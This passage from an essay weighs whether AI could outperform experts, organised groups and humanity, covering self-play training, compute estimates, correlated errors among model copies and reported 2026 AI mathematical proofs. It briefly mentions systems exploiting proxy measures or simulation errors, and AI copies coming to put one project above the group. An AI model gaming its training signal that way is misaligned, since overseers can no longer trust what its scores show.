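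Human raters are a partial remedy, but they become less useful as models catch up with them. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) ask how a model can keep improving once it is as good as its supervisors. If checking is much easier than solving, the supervisors can still judge work they couldn't have done. Otherwise, they may reward answers that merely look right.

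Even a perfect verifier isn't enough if the problems are poor. In Go, every game against an equal opponent is a new problem of about the right difficulty. In many recent systems, a language model writes its own problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues distinguish three roles that one model can play: a proposer that sets tasks, a solver and a verifier. They cite a system whose proposer drifted towards trivial tasks, such as a function that returns whatever number it receives. Other such systems improved early and then declined.

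To find out why, they ran a small experiment with three kinds of programming tasks. The solver had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer could check every answer by running the code. They used epiplexity to estimate how much a given model could learn from the tasks. The estimate was highest for writing programs from examples, and stronger proposers set more instructive tasks. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the estimate fluctuated sharply instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks became repetitive.

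Some systems reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time, because the solver learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. With success rate p, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Difficulty alone doesn't guarantee progress, because a proposer can keep setting equally hard variations on one theme. Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves, increasing the model's capacity, and having it look for outside material to base new tasks on. They describe their experiments as diagnostic and note that few people have yet tested epiplexity as a measure.

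### Where checks are slow, costly or disputed

Liu, Qi and colleagues say their approach currently works only where answers are easy to check, and they suggest that in healthcare, checking an answer may be harder than producing one. A doctor can recommend a treatment in a minute, but it may take years to learn whether it was right. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second during its first run, whereas a trial that follows patients for five years can be run only eight times, one after another, in a forty-year career.

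Medical results are also noisier than the result of a game of Go, which is exact. If one treatment helps 52 per cent of patients and another 50 per cent, a trial needs roughly 10,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. Researchers can save time by measuring something quicker, such as blood pressure instead of deaths, but a system trained on the substitute will learn to improve that instead. But hospitals already hold many scans along with biopsy results that show what was really there, so a system that reads scans can practise against known answers.

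Politics is also harder because people disagree about what a good result is. An AI could learn to predict how a tax would affect employment, prices and the deficit, and be scored against the actual figures. But no experiment will determine how much unemployment is acceptable in exchange for lower prices, so somebody has to choose the measure, as with Ashby's machine for organising society.

Long-range strategy produces very few results, and they are hard to interpret. A company that bets on a technology for twenty years learns whether it prospered, but not which of its many decisions were responsible or what would have happened otherwise. Simulations can provide more practice. Simulated chess has the same rules as real chess, but a simulated war or market is only as accurate as its assumptions, and a system that practises long enough will exploit errors in those assumptions.

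So the loop should produce its largest gains in games, formal mathematics and much of programming. Gains should be smaller in laboratory science, where progress is limited by the speed of experiments, and smallest in fields where nobody can agree on a score. This unevenness matters most for the best-expert reading and the two above it, because a system can fail them through a single weak area. Some skills may carry over between fields, though how far is uncertain. For example, a model that has learned from mathematics to test its assumptions might do the same when making a diagnosis.

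Slow feedback doesn't by itself keep an AI below human level, because people learn under the same conditions. A doctor sees the long-term results of a few thousand treatments at most, and a statesman might face two or three major wars. An AI that gets little practice in these fields can still combine the records of millions of patients or of every documented war. The human experts it has to beat are also further from the best possible performance than a chess champion is.

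## How speed, numbers and quality could take an AI past humanity as a whole

An AI that outperforms every individual expert may still do worse than those experts working together. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that a mind greater than ours could take, and each suggests a different way to outperform a large group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer. One system could have all three advantages, though they help with different kinds of task.

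### Speed

In Bostrom's example, a simulated human brain that ran 10,000 times faster than a real one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Speed helps most with long chains of thought in which each step depends on the one before. A mind running a thousand times faster than a mathematician's can do a thousand years of such work in one year, which a thousand mathematicians working together can't.

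Genewein and colleagues' definition would give an AI one year to outdo 200,000 years of combined work by a team of 20,000 experts. To do that by speed alone, a single mind as able as one of the experts would have to run about 200,000 times as fast. The speed needed would be lower in practice, because a team that size spends much of its time on coordination. Today's language models are still far slower than that. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 75 words a second, roughly 30 times as fast as a person talks.

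Fast thinking also does little for work that consists mostly of waiting. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and the AI thinks s times faster, the project takes

1 − f + f/s

of its original time. Suppose a new drug needs four years of thought and six years of trials, one after the other. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the four years to about a day and a half, but the project would still take six years.

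### How many brains' worth of computing power exists

Whether AI could surpass humanity through numbers depends on how many human-level minds the world's computers could run. Nobody knows how many, but two published estimates allow a rough calculation.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would be enough. The range comes mainly from counting signals. Roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the connections between a person's neurons each second, and imitating each one might take between 1 and 100 operations. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent.

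The other estimate is of how much computing the world's AI chips can do. The research group Epoch AI measures this in units of one H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chips are compared by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were running. Together, those 16 million could do about 3.2 × 10²² operations a second. Dividing this by the rate needed for one brain gives the number of "brain-equivalents".

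| Operations a second per brain | Brain-equivalents, end of 2025 | People for each brain-equivalent | Year when they match 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 2.5 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 250 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 320,000 | 25,000 | 2036 |
| 10²¹ | 32 | 250 million | 2046 |

The last column assumes that the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate the total grows tenfold about every 2.4 years, so a hundredfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by less than five years. The date depends more on the growth rate. In the 10¹⁵ case, growth of 1.5-fold a year would delay it from 2031 to 2039.

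Growth at the present rate would soon become very expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The computing power a dollar buys has historically grown by about 30 per cent a year. For total computing power to keep growing 2.6-fold a year, spending would have to double every year, reaching $32 trillion in 2031, almost a third of what the world now produces. The 2031 date therefore looks unlikely unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

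Most tasks, however, occupy far fewer than eight billion people. UNESCO counted about nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. Even if a brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the chips running at the end of 2025 had the raw computing power of 320,000 brains, and they can run around the clock. On hardware alone, an AI could already outnumber many of the teams it would have to beat under the organised-group reading.

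No single developer controls all those chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI the largest share of the five labs it covers, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). At 10¹⁵ operations per brain, that is about 3.5 million brain-equivalents. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers and the rest for research and training.

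### Why equal computing power is not equal intelligence

A brain-equivalent is an amount of computation, and a computer can perform that much without doing anything intelligent. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in a region that helps coordinate movement, but it can't do algebra. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and he doesn't estimate how long that will take. Brain-equivalents can also overstate the computation a task needs, because software needn't imitate a brain. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person while using a tiny fraction of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

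Peak arithmetic is a poor guide even to how many AI agents a chip can run, because memory and the connections between chips are often the limit. Epoch AI has a separate index of the capacity to run agents. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak operations in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of this capacity. The world's total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of artificial minds grew at the same rate, the 10¹⁵ case would reach eight billion in 2029 instead of 2031, though Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. The index also measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with one real model, a leading Blackwell chip produced about half the predicted output.

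### What copies gain

If someone does write the software, a developer can copy the trained model as often as the hardware allows, whereas a society that wants another human expert has to wait for a child to grow up and study. Every copy starts with everything the original knows, and if one learns something useful, the developer can train all the others on it. When somebody retires, a human team loses a good deal of knowledge that a group of copies could keep.

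Copies can also send each other long documents instantly, and they start out with the same tendencies, so they have less reason than employees to hoard information or compete for promotion. Their aims can still differ. Two copies that negotiate a sale for opposing customers have opposing instructions, and a copy that has worked on one project for months may come to put that project's success above the whole group's.

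Even if copies of an AI can communicate easily, each can read only so much of what the others write. The calculations behind Epoch AI's index assume an agent that works with about 262,000 tokens of text, or around 400 pages, at a time. If a million copies each wrote one page a day, each copy could keep only one page in 2,500 of that day's output in view. They would need editors, summaries and departments, much as people do.

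### Why a million copies may be worth ten voters

Copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, like the jurors who all trusted the forged document. Statisticians can measure how severe this problem is.

Suppose n voters are each right with probability p, and r is the correlation between any two voters' results. An r of 0 means no correlation, and an r of 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

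p(1 − p)/n · (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. So n correlated voters produce as steady a result as

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. A million copies at r = 0.1 are worth about ten independent voters. Ten million copies are also worth about ten, because the number never exceeds 1/r.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for the majority's verdict on yes-or-no questions. In its model, each voter's error depends partly on a factor that all the voters share, and ρ measures how strong that factor is. If each voter is right with probability α, the chance that the majority is wrong can't fall below

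Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from the standard bell curve is less than x. When α is 0.6 and ρ is 0.1, the limit is about 21 per cent. Condorcet's jury of independent voters with the same ability would come as close to certainty as anyone liked.

Measured correlations between AI models are much higher than 0.1. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. At that level, any number of models is equivalent to at most about 1.3 independent forecasters. The same paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which by the formula makes a human crowd of any size equivalent to at most three to ten independent forecasters. Humanity does have an advantage in variety, but a far smaller one than its population of eight billion suggests.

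Results on legal questions are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and found that errors correlate more strongly among more accurate models. If that trend continues, better models won't restore the lost variety. Among the chess players who taught Zhang and colleagues' models, the stronger ones also chose less varied moves.

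*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models judge whether software packages involve cryptography, and calculated that their answers were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. But the calculation included their correct answers. Competent models would agree that an encryption library involves cryptography even if their mistakes were unrelated, so this low figure probably exaggerates how much their mistakes overlap.

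All these studies compared different models, and copies of one model should be even more alike. A developer can add some variety by raising the temperature or by giving copies different documents and instructions. This helps with random errors, but much less with mistakes that come from training, such as a false claim that appears in nearly every source.

The formula applies only when the copies vote on the same question. If they divide a large program into a million parts, each can contribute its full share of the work however similar their errors are, though a shared error may appear in many parts. Extra copies can also help more when a verifier, rather than a vote, selects the answer. On 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote failed to pick it out. A reliable check could have found it. Large numbers of copies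 should therefore be most valuable where answers are easy to check.

### Whether numbers can replace quality

Some problems may require a better mind, however many ordinary ones are available. Suppose a discovery depends on having twelve ideas in mind at once. A strong thinker has each idea with a probability of one half, independently of the rest, and succeeds about once in 4,000 attempts. A weaker thinker has each idea with a probability of one tenth and succeeds once in a trillion attempts. If eight billion weaker thinkers tried once each, the chance that any of them succeeded would be less than 1 per cent.

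Now suppose that the thinkers can write down each idea and recognise that it is useful before they have the others. One in ten of them has any given idea, so a few dozen people would probably have all twelve between them. The difference in ability that eight billion people could not make up for earlier now hardly matters. Much of the dispute about quality is about whether hard problems can be split into parts in this way, and whether anyone can recognise a useful part before seeing the whole.

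Bostrom argues that important abilities may exist that no human has. He points to people with normal general intelligence who lack one particular mental ability. Some people can't recognise faces, for example, and need laborious methods to do what others do at a glance. By the same reasoning, all of us may lack abilities that would make certain sciences easy, and we wouldn't notice, because nobody around us has them. This argument makes such abilities plausible, but people with enough time might still reach the same results by a longer route.

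The physicist David Deutsch thinks they always could. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He is replying to Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the obstacle is something else, he takes Rees's claim to mean that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

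Deutsch can accept that no number of chimpanzees would discover quantum theory, because he thinks that people can create explanations and chimpanzees can't. He thinks this is the only such threshold, and that we have already crossed it. His view is weaker against the possibility that a human mind can't take in some explanations, perhaps because they make sense only to someone who can hold a thousand connected facts in mind at once. Deutsch would answer that people can invent concepts that combine many facts into one, as "temperature" does for the motions of countless molecules. That has worked very often, but nobody has proved that it always will.

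Even if Deutsch is right, an AI could surpass humanity. His claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time and memory, but every contest limits both. A research community that needs a century to understand what an AI discovers in a week has lost under any published definition that includes a deadline. An AI that can create explanations would also be a universal explainer in Deutsch's sense, so it would have no advantage in quality over people and would have to win through speed, memory and numbers.

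### The view that intelligence is social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in Science, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people pass on knowledge so that no individual had to rediscover it, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain without understanding what the accounts did for the economy.

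They see the same pattern inside AI models. In an experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning, they and their colleagues found that the text often reads like a debate in which different voices question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models did better on hard problems. Reinforcement learning that rewards only accuracy also makes the style more common.

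Evans and colleagues expect agents to extend this by splitting into copies that each take on part of a problem, form their own smaller groups when stuck, and merge their results. They foresee eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and they want researchers to put as much effort into institutions for those agents as into the agents themselves.

The experiment is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence against a single powerful mind, because all the voices in the debate came from one model. A system that holds the debate internally could be the kind of mind that, according to the essay, we should stop expecting. The argument from history has a similar weakness. If past leaps came from better organisation, that may be because nobody could improve the human brain, whereas engineers can change both how a model works and how its copies cooperate.

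Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied in a friendly blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He says that people in groups also make each other stupider, and that the diminishing returns on science spending suggest collective intelligence doesn't keep growing with size. The gains and losses in intelligence from being in a group may now roughly cancel out, he suggests, and both people and agents trained on human knowledge may face "a wall of stupidity". He doesn't claim to know this, but he argues that the opposite story has no better support. He thinks everyone, himself included, should stop arguing from analogies with human society.

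Holme is right that the essay can't establish whether more agents will help or hinder, but his evidence for a wall is weak. Science may yield less per dollar because earlier researchers made the easier discoveries, even if scientists cooperate as well as ever. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, so human knowledge had not reached a wall in that field at least.

### Whether a million copies count as one AI

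Genewein and colleagues count millions of AI instances as a single superintelligence. The argument for this is that the copies share a design, can share what they learn, and may answer to one controller. But a company's employees also share information and answer to one board, and Evans and colleagues note that a corporation or a state has a single legal standing. If good coordination makes the copies one agent, it is hard to see why a well-run laboratory with hundreds of people shouldn't count as one too.

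The individual reading becomes too easy to meet if all the copies count as one AI. A million copies of a mediocre translator could translate a library overnight, which no person could do, and the copies would win the comparison without being clever if such bulk work were given enough weight. The best-expert reading is harder to meet this way because it also covers tasks where more copies don't help, such as choosing a chess move in one second. The copies would still fail it if they all shared a weakness.

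Whether copies of an AI count as one AI or many matters most for the organised-group and all-humanity readings. If each copy counts as a separate AI, only speed or quality could take one of them past a large human group. If the copies count together, numbers can do it as well. Either definition is defensible, but anyone who has to compete with the copies faces all of them at once.

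## AI measured against the joint results of human groups

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem and announced a solution a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This compares the agents with everyone who had worked on the problem, rather than with one mathematician. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

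Nobody had solved the problem before, so on this task the AI surpassed every person and every existing team. The best-expert and organised-group readings require it to do that on every task. The all-humanity reading is harder to apply, because people might eventually have found a proof, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

### Focusing waves and turning needles

If you disturb the water evenly all round the rim of a circular pool, the ripples meet in the middle and pile up for a moment. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which holds that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their peak. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) places it at the top of a tower of conjectures about waves, each of which implies the one below.

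Several larger conjectures in harmonic analysis can be true only if the Kakeya conjecture is. In 1917, Sōichi Kakeya asked how little area a needle can sweep while turning to point in every direction. The modern version gives the needle some thickness and asks how fast the space it needs can shrink as the needle gets thinner. The conjecture says that the space shrinks very slowly. Mathematicians worked on the three-dimensional case for five decades before Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025, as Quanta Magazine reported in *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025).

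On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the company's statement in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). The crucial step was a new auxiliary differential equation. A day later OpenAI had the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best earlier result on local smoothing was a 2019 proof by Guth, Wang and Zhang for two dimensions.

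Shaoming Guo of the University of Wisconsin told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that nearly half the harmonic analysts he knew of were working on these problems or had worked on them. On this task, the AI went beyond what a large part of a research field had managed in 35 years, which meets the standard of the organised-group reading. It is weaker evidence for the all-humanity reading, because people had settled two difficult cases in the previous seven years and may have been on their way to settling the rest.

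### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628, which is 130 too high. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you are counting up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000. Mathematicians tried to prove the conjecture for 167 years, and they proved many other theorems by assuming it is true.

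On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof resolving the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day with several independent proof checkers, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

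The winner here was a person and an AI working together. Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since university, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) describes him as better placed than almost anyone to do it. According to his own note, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* on the blog thezvi, he planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the right analogue of that setting. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". The argument derives from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem.

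The case supports the organised-group reading for a team of one mathematician and an AI, but only indirectly for the AI alone. Still, many gifted people had tried before, and Alpöge's main advantage over them was Claude. Alpöge and Claude also had a recent start from another AI. The timeline in Alpöge's note begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI published, and ends less than six weeks later.

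Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but he says it is far from ready and has several problems. If he or others can repair it, people could have solved the Riemann hypothesis within a few years without AI, and the proof Alpöge announced would be very weak evidence for the all-humanity reading.

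### An exponent that experts had guessed wrong

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The school method of multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ multiplications, because the answer has n² entries and each needs n multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply two-by-two grids using seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger grids can be split into quarters repeatedly, and applying his method at each split reduces the count further. For grids with 1,024 rows, the school method needs 1,073,741,824 multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* (2026).

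Strassen's method lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.37. It can't be below 2, since a computer has to produce all n² entries. Many researchers expected the true value to be exactly 2, but they had no proof. According to *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

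OpenAI's answer is 9/4. In October 2026 the company published an AI-generated method that gets as close to this exponent as one likes, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. According to the Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any exact method that uses ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For the grids with 1,024 rows, this minimum is about 3 million.

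The proof works by contradiction and starts from a seemingly unrelated task, checking several separate lists for repeated items. A network of simple operations can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbouring items. If the exponent were below 9/4, the identities that made matrix multiplication that fast could also be used to combine many of these networks into one that is smaller than the task allows. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the number than that anyone could prove a value above 2 at all. The article also mentions a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which the bound checked by Lean rules out for methods without division.

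The model did not reach this result by pooling opinions, which is one explanation of how AI gets ahead of people. A model that takes a vote among its sources can beat each of them when their errors are scattered, as the chess models did. But here a vote would have returned 2, the most popular guess, which was wrong. An average of all the guesses would have fallen between 2 and 2.37 and might have hit 2.25 by luck, but without a proof.

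Another such case is the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had long accepted. It concerns puzzles about whether some setting of yes-or-no switches satisfies a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest lists must multiply by at least some fixed factor with every added switch. Hundreds of papers assume this. In October an OpenAI model proved the hypothesis false, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof.

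In May, an OpenAI model had also disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and thought that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model, which OpenAI was testing on a collection of his problems, found arrangements in which the number grows faster than he thought possible. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, pointed out that people who worked on the problem mostly shared Erdős's belief and so looked for a proof. He attributed the AI's success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a knowledge of many techniques, which let it try approaches that people had dismissed.

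According to Bloom, the advantage was more in speed and breadth than in quality, and people could have found the counterexample if enough of them had looked. That fits the organised-group reading well. Real research communities neglect approaches that nobody believes in, because a young mathematician who spends five years on one may end up without a job. The all-humanity reading imagines an ideal humanity that would assign somebody to every such approach.

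Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the matrix paper also contained a result OpenAI had not announced. One of its intermediate steps gives a new minimum size for any circuit that checks a list for repeats. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the number of logic gates has to grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been stuck on results of this type since the early 1970s.

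### Hurricane forecasts

A weather service is a better example of an organised group than a scattered research community. At the US National Hurricane Center, specialists compare several computer models, decide which to trust for a given storm, and issue one official forecast. The forecast's error can be measured once the storm has passed.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model made its first forecasts in the 2025 season. In a preliminary analysis of 13 Atlantic storms, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that its five-day forecasts missed the storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. It also did better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025). *The best hurricane forecasts of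 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, examined the whole season and found that the model beat all other computer guidance on both track and strength, though not for every storm. The meteorologist Michael Lowry called it the best-performing computer model "that we've ever seen" in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (KJZZ, 2026).

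The 2025 results meet the organised-group reading for predicting where a storm will go. They also count against the stronger form of the derivation claim, which concerns what the contributors can do together. The model learned from decades of weather data, and the center's Dan Brown told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline for its training (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, AFP, 2026). A system made from meteorologists' joint work thus outdid their joint forecast. It could do so because the training data recorded what storms had done as well as what forecasters had expected.

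It is odd that the official forecasts lost to DeepMind's model, because the center started using AI models in June 2025 and its specialists could have matched the model by copying it. In the first season they could hardly have known that it was the best. They may also have had good reasons not to follow it, since Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and a town deciding whether to evacuate needs steadier advice.

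By October 2026, the National Hurricane Center was deferring to DeepMind's model. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the center based its forecast closely on that model's when Hurricane Isaias formed, although the physics-based models mostly pointed to a weaker storm on a different track. According to KJZZ, the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, in the area DeepMind's model had predicted from the start. This deference was good for people in Florida, but it spoils the comparison between the model and the forecasters. The more closely the official forecast follows the model, the smaller the gap between them becomes, even if the forecasters' own skill stays the same. A fair comparison would need a group of forecasters who never see the AI's output, and no responsible weather service would arrange that during a hurricane.

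### Crowds of skilled forecasters

AI does less well at forecasting political and economic events. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and their combined forecast is a strong standard. Accuracy is commonly measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. At that time AI did not meet the organised-group reading for this task. The institute projected that models would draw level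 around November 2026, but that was an extrapolation from a trend.

Human forecasters and AI have both predicted AI's progress poorly. In 2026 superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year, as Understanding AI reports. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected one in about 2035. According to thezvi, Claude gave the proof a 0.05 per cent chance of appearing within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. One surprise isn't enough to rank forecasters, since events with a probability of 10 per cent should happen one time in ten. But Claude's forecast is a good example of uneven ability, because a version of the same model had just helped to produce the proof.

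### How much the comparisons leave out

All the mathematical results started from the human literature. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that an AI proof from October, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026). Such earlier work isn't always credited. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* argues that a passage in one of the company's papers closely resembles a section of a ten-year-old paper that it doesn't cite. Starting from the literature didn't give AI an unfair advantage, because its human rivals had the same literature. But AI beat the mathematical community by building on what the community already knew, and nobody has shown that AI could have reached that point alone.

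People also chose the problems. OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved, and mathematicians were already getting close to a solution. "Everyone agreed that this would be the next one," the mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had started work on it before OpenAI did, announced a stronger solution, so the AI may have been only slightly ahead.

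Failures get far less attention than successes. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The model had tried 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* on the Czech site Root.cz. If both figures are right, it produced something on about 9 per cent of them. Some of the papers covered only part of a problem, and OpenAI soon withdrew three because of a sign error. A score of 9 per cent is still remarkable, since the community had by definition solved none of these problems. But testing only open problems favours the AI, because it leaves out every problem that people had already solved, including any that the AI would have failed.

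The effort people had already made is the hardest thing to measure. Ten thousand agents working for a week amount to about 190 years of work by one agent. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios. Information Age reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that the company had used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies their allegations. If their figure is right, the money would have paid 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year. Nobody has counted the years people spent on Navier–Stokes, and nobody knows what 100 mathematicians could have done working on it full time. Some famous problems have very few people working on them at any one time, because the chance of success is so small. On others, one person may have done most of the work. Jake Boggan had spent 24 years trying to prove one of the conjectures in the October release,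 according to Root.cz.

Whether AI won also depends on what the task was. If it was to produce a correct proof, AI won. Many mathematicians would say the task is to understand why something is true, and by that standard the results so far are poor. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of that proof doesn't match the written one, though Hansen expects the Lean version to be a valid solution (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Henry Yuen complains that another OpenAI proof, in his own field of quantum computing, spends pages on routine preparation and then introduces the crucial idea in passing (Yuen, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*).

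Eugenia Cheng goes further and compares the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a fine achievement but not mountaineering (*What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, The Week). That seems too strict, because mathematicians have always wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true as well as why. But understanding why is a large job. Alpöge's work with Claude runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

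## Whether capability growth depends on the answer

Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and most arguments for very rapid growth in AI capability still follow his. For growth, the relevant comparison is between AI and the people who design it, since most of humanity has nothing to do with that work. Someone who thinks an AI could never be smarter than all of humanity therefore can't dismiss Good's prediction on that ground alone.

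### What each step of Good's argument needs

Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reproduces Good's passage, which is three sentences long and contains four steps.

| Step | What has to be true |
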